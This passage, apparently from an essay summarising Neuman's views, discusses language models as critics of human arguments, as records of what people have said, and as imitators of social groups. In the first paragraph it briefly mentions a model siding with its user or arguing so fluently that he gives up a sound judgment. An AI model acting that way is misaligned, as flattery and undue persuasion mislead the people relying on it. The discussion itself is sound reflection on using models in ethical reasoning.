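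A model has a better claim as a critic of human judgments, because people can learn from a critic without trusting it. Suppose a landlord asks a model to find weaknesses in his argument against limiting rents. It points out that he also opposes a neighbour's right to charge whatever she likes for access to a shared road. He can check for himself whether the two views conflict, however the model arrived at the point. But the model may take his side, or argue so fluently that he gives up a sound judgment. He can reduce the first risk by describing the dispute without saying which party he is. To guard against the second, he can ask for the best case on each side and change his mind only for a reason he could explain to his tenant.

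A model can also be a record of what people have said. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models' ethical judgments may reveal something about the culture they come from. A philosopher looking for objections to the difference principle could ask a model how a Confucian, a trade unionist and a small farmer have argued about inequality, and might find a consideration she had missed. But Neuman points out that rich, literate and well-connected people produce more of the surviving text, outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups, and English has a privileged place. Further training alters the record again. A developer could add neglected traditions but would have to decide how much weight to give them, and Neuman thinks there is no neutral way to do that.

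A model's imitation of a group does not show what its members think. Neuman would compare the answers of models assigned particular identities with those of real people who have them, looking at disagreements and reasons as well as average opinion. Even an accurate imitation would not replace consultation, because people have political standing as well as opinions. He uses the term "technocratic ventriloquism" for asking a model what an affected community would say instead of asking the community. A city that planned to ration help for tenants facing eviction could use a model to prepare better questions for them, but it would still need the tenants' own answers.
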